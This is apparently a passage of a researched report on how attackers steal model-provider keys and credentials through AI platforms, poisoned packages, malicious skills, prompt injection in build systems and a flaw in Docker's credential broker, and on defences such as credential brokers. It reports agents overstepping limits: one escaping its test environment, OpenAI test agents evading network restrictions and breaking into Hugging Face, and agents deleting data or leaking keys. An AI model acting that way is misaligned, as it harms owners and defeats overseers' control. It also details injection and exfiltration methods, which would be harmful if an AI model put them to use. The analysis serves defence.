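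### Stealing keys that the screen hides

The next confirmed theft was from Comet, which makes Opik, a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. Opik can have one model grade another's answers, so it stores keys for model providers. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Comet's disclosure of an intrusion between 24 and 26 October. The intruder used a key from an inactive user account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces, then took 29 API keys. Comet used these keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and no user could see them.

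Opik hides saved provider keys but still sends them whenever it contacts the provider. If an attacker could change the provider's address to their own server's without re-entering the key, Opik would send them the saved key. Comet has not said exactly how the intruder got the keys, but its fix makes this explanation likely, because Opik now requires users to re-enter the key whenever they change the address.

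On Moltbook, someone who could read the database could take tokens and use them to write. At Comet, the intruder probably did the reverse, using permission to edit a setting to obtain a secret they could not read directly. The inactive account had no administrator rights, so it might have looked harmless in a permissions review.

Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. The activity suggests someone had tried the keys, but Brinsa gives no figure for how much they used. Based on its access logs, Comet says the intruder did not reach customers' data or keys.

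### A bad October for AI platforms

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, list nine platforms besides Comet that disclosed security incidents in October, and they added three more in early November. The twelve include Railway, which hosted the database that PocketOS lost. Read and McCarthy, who work for Wiz, attribute the incidents to attackers using AI agents, often to steal access to models. That explanation is plausible, but at least three of the twelve companies had not said how the attackers got in, and a disclosed incident does not always involve stolen keys.

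OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, was one of the nine. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), the confirmed breach may have exposed provider keys belonging to 1.4% of users. OpenCode told those users to cancel the keys.

The evidence of misuse is stronger at Braintrust, another platform for evaluating AI applications. In May, attackers got into one of its cloud accounts, which probably gave them access to customers' provider keys. SecurityWeek reports that at least one customer was affected and that three others saw suspicious spikes in their AI usage.

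*Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), from the login company WorkOS, traces the unauthorized access to a security researcher whose AI agent had escaped its testing environment. The incident should therefore not be counted among thefts by criminals, although Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, groups WorkOS with the autumn's other victims.

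### AI tools that search for keys

Attackers can automate much of the search for keys. One of their targets is LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from a company's software to several model providers. It stores the providers' keys and adds the right one to each request, so a break-in can expose all of them at once. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, holds similar keys.

Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes a campaign recorded by MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy servers. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool that lets a language model carry out hacking tasks, to search exposed LiteLLM and Dify servers for keys to model providers and other services. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) suggests that the attackers would target any exposed program of this kind. Because the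 evidence comes from decoys, it does not show how many real servers the attackers got into.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a smaller set of decoys, in which a researcher left fake Amazon cloud credentials on servers that appeared to belong to careless developers. Over six days in late August and early September, one operator took 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried the credentials on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and asked for its cheapest model, presumably to check whether the credentials worked before spending more on them. The operator also looked for the settings files of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor.

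An owner who notices a leaked key within a minute could therefore still be too late. But hrbrmstr's decoys recorded only one operator, and others may be slower.

Microsoft (2026) reports three real compromises of AI systems. In one, attackers on a LiteLLM server collected secrets, copied data from a database and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers also tried to exploit LiteLLM's MCP features on decoy systems. One flaw let them skip the login, and another let them run commands through a page for testing MCP servers.

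The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. By then, the tool's developer had removed it from GitHub, but other people had copies. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Amazon executives say that such tools can leave recognizable traces even when the attackers move fast and blend in.

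It is hard to say how quickly these attacks are increasing. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes "explosive growth" in successful ones over about three weeks in November, but part of that growth may come from companies getting better at recognizing when an attacker used an agent.

### The resale of model access

A thief can use a stolen model key directly or sell access to it. Security companies call this LLMjacking or token jacking. The "tokens" here are the small pieces of text that providers count to bill for model use, not the access tokens that log a program in.

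The resale works roughly like this:

1. A thief collects keys, or session tokens from people who are logged in to AI services.
2. A program called a checker tests which of them still work. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found sellers advertising these programs alongside the stolen tokens.
3. The reseller adds the working keys to a proxy, a server that passes customers' requests to the model provider.
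4. Customers pay the reseller a low price, and the provider charges the key's owner.

Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, reported that stolen keys can reach such proxies within minutes, according to Smith's *AI Token Jacking*. Because the requests carry a valid key, the provider has to recognize the theft from unusual usage. The key's owner may not notice until the bill arrives.

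The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its findings. One reseller, CloseRouter, offered the Chinese model GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official price of $1.12.

A low price does not prove that the reseller is using stolen keys. GLM is an open-weights model, so a reseller can run it on its own machines. Okta also describes resellers that abuse free trials and promotional offers, which costs the provider money but does not involve stealing a customer's key.

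Bitsight also found a seller offering a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. The buyer enters the keys, sets a budget and gives the tool a list of targets, and the owners of the keys pay for the scans. A stolen key can help an attacker find more systems to break into, possibly including ones that hold more keys. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify the claim, and the seller had an incentive to exaggerate.

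Mentions of AI agents, MCP and a form of prompt injection rose by 67% on the forums Bitsight studied. Forum posts are weak evidence of how many attacks took place, since criminals also discuss whatever is popular. But other researchers found a campaign in January, described by Techzine, that supplied a marketplace called silver.inc with access to other people's AI systems. By the end of that month, 60% of the attack traffic came from what appeared to be a separate group looking for MCP servers. An MCP server can lead to a company's files and databases, which may be worth much more than free use of a model.

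### Poisoned packages

An attacker can steal keys from many machines at once by putting malicious code into software that people trust. In a confirmed case from August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. GitGuardian counted 2,349 credentials stolen from 1,079 machines.

One of the Nx project's automated jobs on GitHub had a flaw that ran text from the title of a pull request as a command. Attackers used this flaw to get the token for publishing Nx packages. When a developer installed a malicious version, a script searched the machine for secrets and published them in a new repository on the developer's GitHub account.

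The script also looked for AI coding tools on the machine and told them to search the files for secrets, with their permission prompts turned off. Ordinary malware looks in places its author chose in advance, while a coding agent can open unfamiliar files and judge what looks valuable. The agent already has the developer's access, so the attackers did not need to supply a model or a key. However, the script could find many secrets without AI, so the total of 2,349 does not show how many the agents found.

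A month later, the Shai-Hulud worm searched infected machines for credentials. When it found a token for publishing to the npm registry, it automatically added itself to other packages that the token's owner maintained. Developers who installed those packages could then spread it further. The worm took the kinds of keys that coding agents often inherit from a developer's machine, though it did not depend on AI agents.

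Similar attacks followed. LiteLLM (2026) describes the May 2026 "Mini Shai-Hulud" attack, which placed malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, the main registry for Python. One of the PyPI packages was the official package for using Mistral's AI models. LiteLLM was not affected because it connects to Mistral without using that package.

### LiteLLM's forgotten key

LiteLLM was less fortunate in October, when a key it had exposed months earlier let an attacker poison its own package. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes the confirmed attack, which went through several credentials:

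1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file, but they did not cancel the key.
2. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's repositories.
3. On 21 October, the attacker used LiteLLM's release system to publish a malicious version of the package.
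4. The malicious version stole credentials from its users' machines.
5. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the package installed a backdoor, which could let the attacker return, so cancelling the stolen credentials alone would not have made an infected machine safe.

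LiteLLM's own system had built and signed the malicious version, so a valid signature was no protection. The company had already rebuilt that system after an earlier compromise of its package in March, and its *Security Update* (2026) describes the new one as having isolated environments and stronger security checks. These measures are sensible but less useful when the attacker has a token that controls the code going into the system.

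The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000. This probably overstates the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times and some users may never have run it. But a single download by a company could expose credentials for many of its services.

### Malicious skills and vulnerable skills

Attackers have also used skills to spread malware. The security company Koi audited ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and in early February 2026 reported finding 341 malicious skills, most of them from one campaign. By March, the known total had passed 800. Many of these skills posed as useful tools and included instructions to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Some Windows versions also stole OpenClaw's settings and memory files.

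This is confirmed criminal activity, but the number of malicious skills does not measure how many people installed them. Pogorelec also covers FakeGit, a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, but these counts do not measure installations either.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues report a much larger number. They scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%, though a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malware.

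A malicious skill is written to cause harm, so installing it may itself be the attack. A vulnerable skill may come from an honest author who made a mistake that someone else could exploit. For example, a skill for processing invoices might download a script from a website every time it runs. The script may be harmless today, but anyone who takes over the website can replace it, and the agent will run the new version with its usual permissions.

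Liu and colleagues found code patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2% of the skills, but these patterns don't prove that a skill stole anything. Their scanner had a reported precision of 86.7%, so roughly one in eight of its findings was probably wrong. Chen and colleagues labelled about 0.5% of their sample malicious, but they looked only for leaked credentials and would have missed skills that do other kinds of damage.

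### Demonstrations in build systems

Many software projects use a build system, an automated service that tests and packages the code whenever someone proposes a change. Some projects have added coding agents to these systems to review pull requests or sort issues. In 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub and showed that text in a pull request or issue could lead such agents to expose secrets.

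An agent running in a build system needs a key to contact its model and often a token to post comments or change code. The build system commonly supplies both through environment variables. When a stranger opens a pull request, the text of that request enters the agent's prompt. If the agent follows instructions hidden in the text, it may publish the key and token in a comment or a log.

In the GitHub MCP demonstration, the owner had to ask the agent to look at the open issues. In a build system, a stranger may be able to start the agent just by opening a pull request, without the owner doing anything. But many build systems withhold secrets from changes proposed by outsiders, and the attack fails if the agent has nothing to reveal.

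Guan and colleagues showed that the attack could work on several widely used agents, but not how often it would succeed across all projects. The Nx attack is a confirmed case that also began with the text of a pull request. An ordinary program ran that text as a command, without needing a language model to follow it, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attack.

### How far each attack went

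The common pattern is that an attacker reaches text or code that an agent trusts, obtains a credential, and uses it on another service. Some attacks start with a credential and skip the first step, and the evidence often ends before the last one:

| Case | Evidence | Starting point | Credentials | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | Confirmed | An agent that strangers could message | One model API key | Three weeks of model use |
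| Comet | Confirmed | A key from an inactive account | 29 model API keys | Theft of the keys, with signs of use |
| Amazon's decoys | Decoy | Exposed LiteLLM and Dify servers | Provider keys, which the attackers sought | The search for keys |
| hrbrmstr's decoys | Decoy | Files left on web servers | 53 fake cloud credentials | An attempt to run a model |
| Nx | Confirmed | The title of a pull request | A publishing token, then 2,349 credentials | Publication of the stolen secrets, then use of some GitHub tokens |
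| LiteLLM's package | Confirmed | A key exposed in May | A GitHub token, then users' credentials | Tests of stolen cloud credentials |
| ClawHub malware | Confirmed | Instructions in a skill | Passwords and keys on users' machines | Unknown for most victims |
| Build systems | Demonstration | Text in a pull request or issue | Secrets in the build environment | Exposure of the secrets |

In the attacks on Nx and LiteLLM, the attackers first stole a credential from each project, then used it to publish code that stole credentials from the project's users. A single leaked key can therefore harm people who have never had contact with the company that leaked it.

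### What the thefts cost

Nobody knows the total losses. Okta lists three cases: nearly $1 million for one organization, $600,000 in credits for an AI testing organization, and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. The second matches the theft from METR, and the first appears to be the case in Unit 42's report. Adding up figures from different reports would therefore count some thefts twice.

Small teams can lose a lot too. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who were charged about 455 times their usual monthly bill in two days. The developers reported the loss on Reddit and said Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

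These cases are probably not typical, because small thefts rarely make the news. Unit 42 says it has responded to a growing number of cases with "staggering financial losses", but people call an incident-response team mainly when the damage is serious. Other victims may never notice the theft, or may prefer not to tell anyone.

Even when the bill is known, the loss is uncertain. The provider might cancel the bill, and running the models may cost the provider much less than the listed price. A thief who resells the access at a discount also earns less than the victim is charged.

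Besides running up bills with model providers, attacks can disrupt service for customers. After an intrusion in May 2026, Composio (2026), whose platform connects agents to outside services, deleted every customer API key created before a cutoff on 22 May. Customers had about a day to replace their keys before the deletion, and those who missed the deadline had to create a new key to restore service.

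## Why do these flaws keep recurring?

Replacing a stolen key ends one incident, but others keep happening in similar ways. Ganesan looked for a pattern in five of them, including the GitHub MCP demonstration and the Nx attack, and found four classes of failure:

- Exposed keys: the agent, the programs it starts and any code running beside it can read the credential, which then works from anywhere.
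- Safeguards inside the agent: the checks run in the same process they are supposed to restrain, so text that misleads the agent can also defeat the checks.
- Broad scope: the credential permits far more than the task needs and lasts far longer.
- No attribution: the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it.

Ganesan chose incidents that involved coding agents or developers' credentials, so it is no surprise that his classes fit them. A wider set of cases is a better test:

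| Case | Exposed keys | Safeguards inside the agent | Broad scope | No attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP demonstration | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Nx | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Amp's settings file | – | Yes | – | – |
| Replit | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Analytics server tested by Ma and colleagues | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| METR | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | Yes | – | Yes | – |
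| Comet | – | – | Yes | – |
| Moltbook's missing database rules | – | – | – | – |
| OpenClaw gateways behind a proxy | – | – | – | – |

Some of the table's classifications are judgement calls. Replit's code freeze counts as a safeguard inside the agent because it existed only as text in the conversation, and Comet's key counts as too broad because it stayed valid after its owner stopped using the account. Missing attribution could apply to almost every case with a bearer credential, so the table marks only those where it clearly mattered. Missing attribution mostly explains why people notice an attack late, as METR did, rather than why the attack succeeded.

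Moltbook's missing database rules fit none of the four classes and belong in a fifth, for services that fail to check who is calling. The key in Moltbook's web pages was safe to publish, and nobody had to mislead an agent. The main problem was that the database didn't check who was making a request, although the anonymous visitor's permissions could also be called too broad. The fifth class also includes OpenClaw gateways behind a proxy, which treated strangers as local users, and METR's theft, which began with a login that had silently stopped working.

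Exposed keys are common well beyond these cases. GitGuardian analysed what a later version of the Shai-Hulud worm had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them used for automated builds. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine on average, so an owner who deletes a key from one file has probably left several copies behind.

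### Instructions and data in one channel

A conventional program can hold a dangerous permission for years without using it. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) describes a small task-management app in which five functions share six database permissions, although each needs only one. The function that lists tasks could also delete them, but its code never does. To make it delete tasks, an attacker would have to get their own code into the app, perhaps through a malicious package. If an agent had the same permissions, the attacker might only need to add a sentence to its prompt.

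*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, compares this with an older database problem. Web developers used to paste visitors' text into database commands, so a visitor could type a command that the database would run. Prepared statements fixed this. The developer writes a command with blanks, and the database treats whatever fills them as data, even if it looks like a command.

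Language models receive everything in the prompt as a single stream of tokens, with no strict separation between trusted instructions and untrusted text. Developers can mark the trusted parts, as Codex does, and train the model to give them more weight. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a research review, this reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not eliminate it. The review describes prompt injection as an architectural problem that a better system prompt can't remove.

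Strictly separating instructions from data would also make agents less useful. An agent that reads a service's documentation to learn how to call it is following instructions found in data. The owner wants it to follow those instructions but ignore the ones in a malicious email. Prepared statements can treat all user input as data because nobody wants a database to run text from a web form as commands.

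Goel repeated his four tests with simple defences. Removing secrets from the environment, limiting the agent's tools and checking scripts before they ran each ended the unsafe behaviour in the scenario it addressed. Filtering the text for planted instructions only reduced unsafe behaviour from nine runs in ten to five in ten. The tests were small, but the results fit the view that permissions are easy to remove and the channel shared by instructions and data is hard to remove.

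### Permissions that are safe separately

An agent with several tools can do things that no single tool allows. For example, an agent may run in a sandbox with no access to a company's live systems but have permission to start an automated build job that can access them. If the agent can also edit the script that the job runs, it effectively has the job's permissions. Goel calls such build systems privilege amplifiers. In his test, scripts in the build system leaked secrets in all ten runs that had no defences.

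Someone reviewing tools one by one can easily miss such a combination. GitHub's MCP server had more than 90 tools, which makes over 4,000 pairs. Most pairs are harmless, but nobody is likely to check them all, and the number grows whenever the owner connects another server.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, including one that exploited a flaw of this kind in Claude Code. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it let the agent run a basic network test without approval. The agent could also read files containing API keys. Instructions hidden in a code file could get it to include a key in the internet address it was testing, and looking up that address sent the key to the attacker. Reading project files and testing connections are routine for a coding agent.

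An agent can expose a key even when no attacker is involved. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a machine-learning project to finish and upload to a code repository. The project contained fake credentials. At step 36 the agent noticed some of them and called them "not relevant". At step 391 it uploaded a file with a key written into it. It got full marks for the task but failed the hidden safety check.

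### Why the convenient choice wins

Permissions that are too narrow give a new user an error within minutes, while permissions that are too broad cause no visible problem until somebody misuses them. Platform developers therefore hear many more complaints about strict defaults than about loose ones. They also rarely bear the losses from a leak. This may be why OpenClaw runs commands without a sandbox by default, and why new Supabase tables often give anonymous visitors every privilege unless the app's developer adds rules.

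Setup guides have the same bias. GitGuardian cites the guide for a server that works with the design tool Figma, which shows the API key inside a command in the configuration file. Guides for PostgreSQL databases do the same with a complete connection string. A beginner who copies an official example that works has little reason to think it is unsafe.

Even a careful owner can't limit a key's access if the service doesn't allow it. Personal access tokens for Coze, a platform for building agents, often give access to a whole account, according to GitGuardian. Many services behind MCP servers still offer only long-lived keys.

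Keys also stay active after they are no longer needed, because owners put off cancelling them. Among GitGuardian's customers, about 60% of the problems its software flagged were long-lived secrets, while 5% were public leaks. These shares depend on which problems the software looks for, but they suggest that most of the risk builds up before anything becomes public.

### AI-written code that nobody reads

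Many people now build software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little inspection, which is known as vibe coding. Moltbook's founder built the site this way, and the broken login at METR was in AI-written code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 vibe-coded apps that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. Software written by hand often has vulnerabilities too, so this figure alone doesn't show that vibe coding is less secure. The paper also cites research in which developers using AI assistants wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it.

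GitGuardian found that Claude Code commits leaked secrets at about twice the overall rate in 2025. The Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13 by December, roughly matching the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, although the rate seems to have started falling before then.

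Claude Code's yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, doesn't quite match its monthly rates, because it is higher than the rate in its worst month. Roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was only 13, so the other months would have had to average close to 40. GitGuardian may have calculated the yearly and monthly rates differently, but it doesn't say so. The summer gap was probably real, but the average gap over the year is uncertain.

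Several other things could explain the gap:

- From April, Claude Code commits were on average about twice as long as others. Twice as many secrets in twice as many lines is about the same rate per line. The difference in length had also disappeared by the end of the year.
- According to GitGuardian, 54% of active developers on GitHub made their first commit in 2025. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) suggests that less experienced developers may lack security awareness and ignore an AI's warnings. If beginners use Claude Code more than others do, their inexperience would raise its rate.
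- GitGuardian identifies AI-assisted commits by labels in their metadata. If someone removes the label, the commit counts as human, which could make the true gap larger or smaller.

The commit data is therefore weak evidence that AI writes leakier code than people do. The Moltbook and METR cases are better evidence that unreviewed AI code can cause serious trouble, because the specific flaw is known in both, but two cases aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

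### Old mistakes or broken assumptions?

Some researchers see most of these flaws as familiar web-security mistakes, made faster and by more people. GitGuardian, which writes that "AI did not invent secrets sprawl," counted 11 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2021, 14 million in 2022 and 18 million in 2023, before coding agents were common. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found 142,479 passwords in 64,045 GitHub repositories. The task-management app with too many permissions also didn't include an agent.

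GitGuardian's totals are approximate. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls them "a vendor measurement, not a census", because they depend on what the company's detectors recognize. GitGuardian has since lowered its count for 2024 from 23.8 million to about 21 million, apparently after improving its filter for false alarms. Even so, the trend clearly began before agents.

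GitGuardian also found a path traversal bug in Smithery, a new kind of platform that hosts MCP servers. Path traversal, which web developers have known about for decades, lets someone request a file outside the folder they are supposed to stay in. This single bug exposed a token that could run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers, which put thousands of customers' keys at risk.

Others argue that access control assumes someone can say in advance what a program is for, and that agents break this assumption. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows its tasks and can request suitable permissions, which the user sees when installing it. An agent gets its task in a sentence, and the task can change halfway through. The permissions it needs for debugging, for instance, depend on where the bug turns out to be.

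Jha and colleagues add that people check less as agents become more autonomous. With a simple assistant, the developer reviews each suggestion before it enters the code. With a fully autonomous agent, the developer may review only the finished app, after the agent has already run commands and installed packages.

Each side is right about different cases. Moltbook's open database and LiteLLM's uncancelled key can be explained without anything specific to agents, and most of the confirmed thefts began with such a mistake. The evidence for harm specific to agents is mostly demonstrations, plus the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, which involved no attacker. The METR case fits both explanations, because a broken login let the thief in and an agent then gave them the key. Prompt injection attacks may also be more common than the record suggests, because a hijacked agent can look like its owner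 in a service's logs.

### Better models or better systems?

There is also a dispute about where to put the defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) distinguishes three places. Model-level defences train the model to resist malicious instructions. Input-level defences filter or mark the text before the model reads it. System-level defences sit outside the model and limit what the agent can do, for example by checking each tool call against a set of rules.

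*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate component should check every action against an explicit policy and block whatever the policy forbids, whether the cause is an attacker or the model's own mistake. Better models would still help, but security shouldn't depend on them alone. Its reasons are roughly these:

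1. Attackers have repeatedly defeated defences built into models, first in image recognition and then in language models.
2. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so a model's reading of them is a poor basis for granting permission.
3. A model may behave differently when someone runs it again or slightly changes the input, but a fixed rule gives the same answer each time.

The paper supports this with the eleven attacks. In all of them, information reached somewhere it shouldn't have, and in at least six the agent had more permission than it needed. The attacks are good evidence that system-level limits could have helped, but they don't show that anyone can build those limits for a general-purpose agent. The paper acknowledges that turning an owner's loosely worded request into a correct policy is an unsolved problem.

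The strongest reply comes from an experiment. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shell and ordinary computing tasks, with malicious instructions hidden in sources such as files and terminal output. The researchers adapted two published system-level defences. One, based on Progent, checked each command against a list of what the task should need. The other set rules for the flow of data before the agent read anything untrusted. Across five models, neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and the Progent version cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with data. Training worked much better. A version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection followed 7.8% of attacks, compared with 29.6% for the original.

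But this may be unfair to the system-level defences. The main measure was the verdict of an AI judge, which was told to count a run as compromised if the agent showed any sign of following the planted text. If an agent tried to send out a key and the defence blocked it, the judge might still have counted a successful attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would count the blocked attempt as a success for the defence. Nguyen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of the defences, which had to interpret free-form shell commands instead of separate tools. These caveats do less to explain the loss of usefulness.

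The same experiments give little reason to wait for better models. GPT-5 followed 26.3% of attacks, while the smaller GPT-5-Nano followed 8.4%. GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, often while carrying out the planted instructions. An owner might therefore see the finished task and suspect nothing. All the tested models are now out of date, and current models may do better.

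*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini followed only 2.83% of malicious emails without any added defence. But an attacker can send many emails, and if each had an independent 2.83% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 94%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist similar ones, but an attacker can vary the wording.

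Another objection is that a capable enough agent will get around any system-level limit. In OpenAI's internal tests, agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get past network restrictions. They then broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the restrictions were incomplete, because the shared service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That seems correct, but one can say something similar after almost any escape. The argument would be stronger with an example of a large system that had no such gap.

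In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two sides. They favour system-level defences but argue that fixed rules fail on open-ended tasks, where even a missing software package can force the agent to change its plan. The popular benchmark AgentDojo can hide this weakness because only 6 of its 97 tasks require such a change. Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge whether a new plan is acceptable, but would show it only a short, structured description, not the raw text that an attacker might have written.

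They also argue that some decisions need a person, however good the model is. If the owner asks the mail assistant to summarize "urgent" messages, only the owner knows what counts as urgent. The same is true when a colleague asks for the budget and the owner has never said who may see it.

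## Can agents use keys without being able to reveal them?

A credential broker lets an agent use a key without seeing it. The broker is a component outside the agent that holds the real key and adds it to approved requests, much as a clerk who holds the company card can order supplies for staff who never see the number. If the model never receives the key, instructions hidden in an email can't make the model repeat it.

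### How a credential broker works

Docker Sandboxes, a product from the container company Docker, runs coding agents in small virtual machines and has a broker on the host computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how it handles keys. With a similar broker, the mail assistant would send a reply like this:

1. The owner gives the mail key to the broker and approves the mail provider's address as a destination.
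2. The agent prepares the request, with a placeholder such as "proxy-managed" where the key belongs.
3. The broker intercepts the request and checks its destination. A stricter broker also checks the action, and might let the agent send mail but not delete it.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
5. The provider's response goes back to the agent without the key. Few services repeat a key in their responses, but a careful broker removes it if one does.

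Other companies offer the same design. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has a proxy that adds keys to requests leaving its sandboxes. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, describes a broker called Kody that works with existing coding assistants.

A broker protects only the credentials that go through it. Docker lets the publisher of an agent configuration pass real OAuth tokens into the sandbox. A developer who signs in to a third-party agent from inside the sandbox may also leave a real token there.

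A placeholder can still expose the key if the broker swaps in the real key anywhere the placeholder appears in a request. Docker has an experimental feature that does this, because some services expect the key in the body instead of the header. If such a service also stores text, an attacker could tell the agent to save the placeholder as a note. The broker would write the real key into the note, and the agent could read it back. Docker recommends its ordinary method, which changes only the header, wherever that works.

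### Sixteen probes of a vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports a test of Corvic Security Vault, a broker. The researchers work for Corvic AI, the company that makes it. On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, a source of economic data. They defined a secure result for each probe in advance.

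They needed to show that the key worked where it should and was absent everywhere else. Otherwise, a sandbox with no internet connection would have passed. They found that:

- GitHub recognized the user's account, although the code making the request had no key.
- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognizable secret, and none of the 12 common credential locations they checked existed.
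- Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no key.
- OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of a key, even while GitHub was connected.
- Requests to two internal addresses that can supply cloud credentials timed out.

All 16 probes, in seven categories, had the expected result, but the FRED connection did not work. FRED requires the key as a parameter in the web address, while the vault's settings put it in a header. The researchers counted this as a functional failure, separate from the security results.

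The failure also makes the FRED experiment less convincing. FRED would have returned the same error message if the vault had sent no key at all, in which case the experiment didn't test whether the broker would send a key to the wrong place. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because its key demonstrably worked.

The researchers did not test whether an approved service could redirect a request elsewhere, or what would happen if an attacker took over an approved service. They also did not test browser tools or the theft of refresh tokens. Their searches relied on known key formats and could have missed keys in other formats. They ran fixed probes, so the results don't show how the vault would perform with an agent under a prompt injection attack. They suggest running an established set of prompt injection attacks next.

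### The approval that Docker never checked

An article on the developer site DZone describes seven similar probes of Docker Sandboxes, and the sandbox passed them all. But between 15 September and 30 November 2026, Docker's broker had a flaw that leaked the key from the host, so a search inside the sandbox would miss it.

The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that other people can publish. A kit lists the services its agent needs and the addresses where the broker should send each key. When a developer first ran a third-party kit, Docker asked them to approve those services and addresses and recorded the answer.

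Peyton Kennedy, the researcher who reported the flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, showed that a later version of the kit could send the key somewhere else. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes the test:

1. Kennedy approved a kit whose only destination for an Anthropic key was Anthropic's API.
2. Kennedy replaced it with a version that named a test server as the destination.
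3. When Kennedy started a new sandbox, Docker found an existing approval for Anthropic and did not ask again.
4. The broker sent the key, which was a dummy, to the test server.

Docker's description of the flaw, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), confirms that the software recorded the approved destinations but did not enforce them. It checked only whether the developer had approved the service.

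The developer had little chance of noticing. The new kit could add its own server to the list of permitted connections without prompting the developer. The log recorded an allowed connection, but not that the broker had added a key. Deleting the sandbox did not remove the approval.

Thirteen built-in services used the same code, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic. By default, a stored key serves every sandbox on the machine, so one malicious kit could expose the key that all the others used. Nobody has reported an attack. An attacker would have needed a kit that the developer had already approved.

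Kennedy scored the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and Docker scored it 5.6 on the same severity scale, because they disagreed about whether to count harm to the provider account behind the stolen key. Kennedy's score seems more realistic, since a thief would run up charges on that account.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026), the broker now checks that the developer approved the destination for that type of credential. If an approval lists no destinations, the broker treats it as missing. According to Docker's documentation, kits in an older format are still exempt and can receive keys without a recorded approval.

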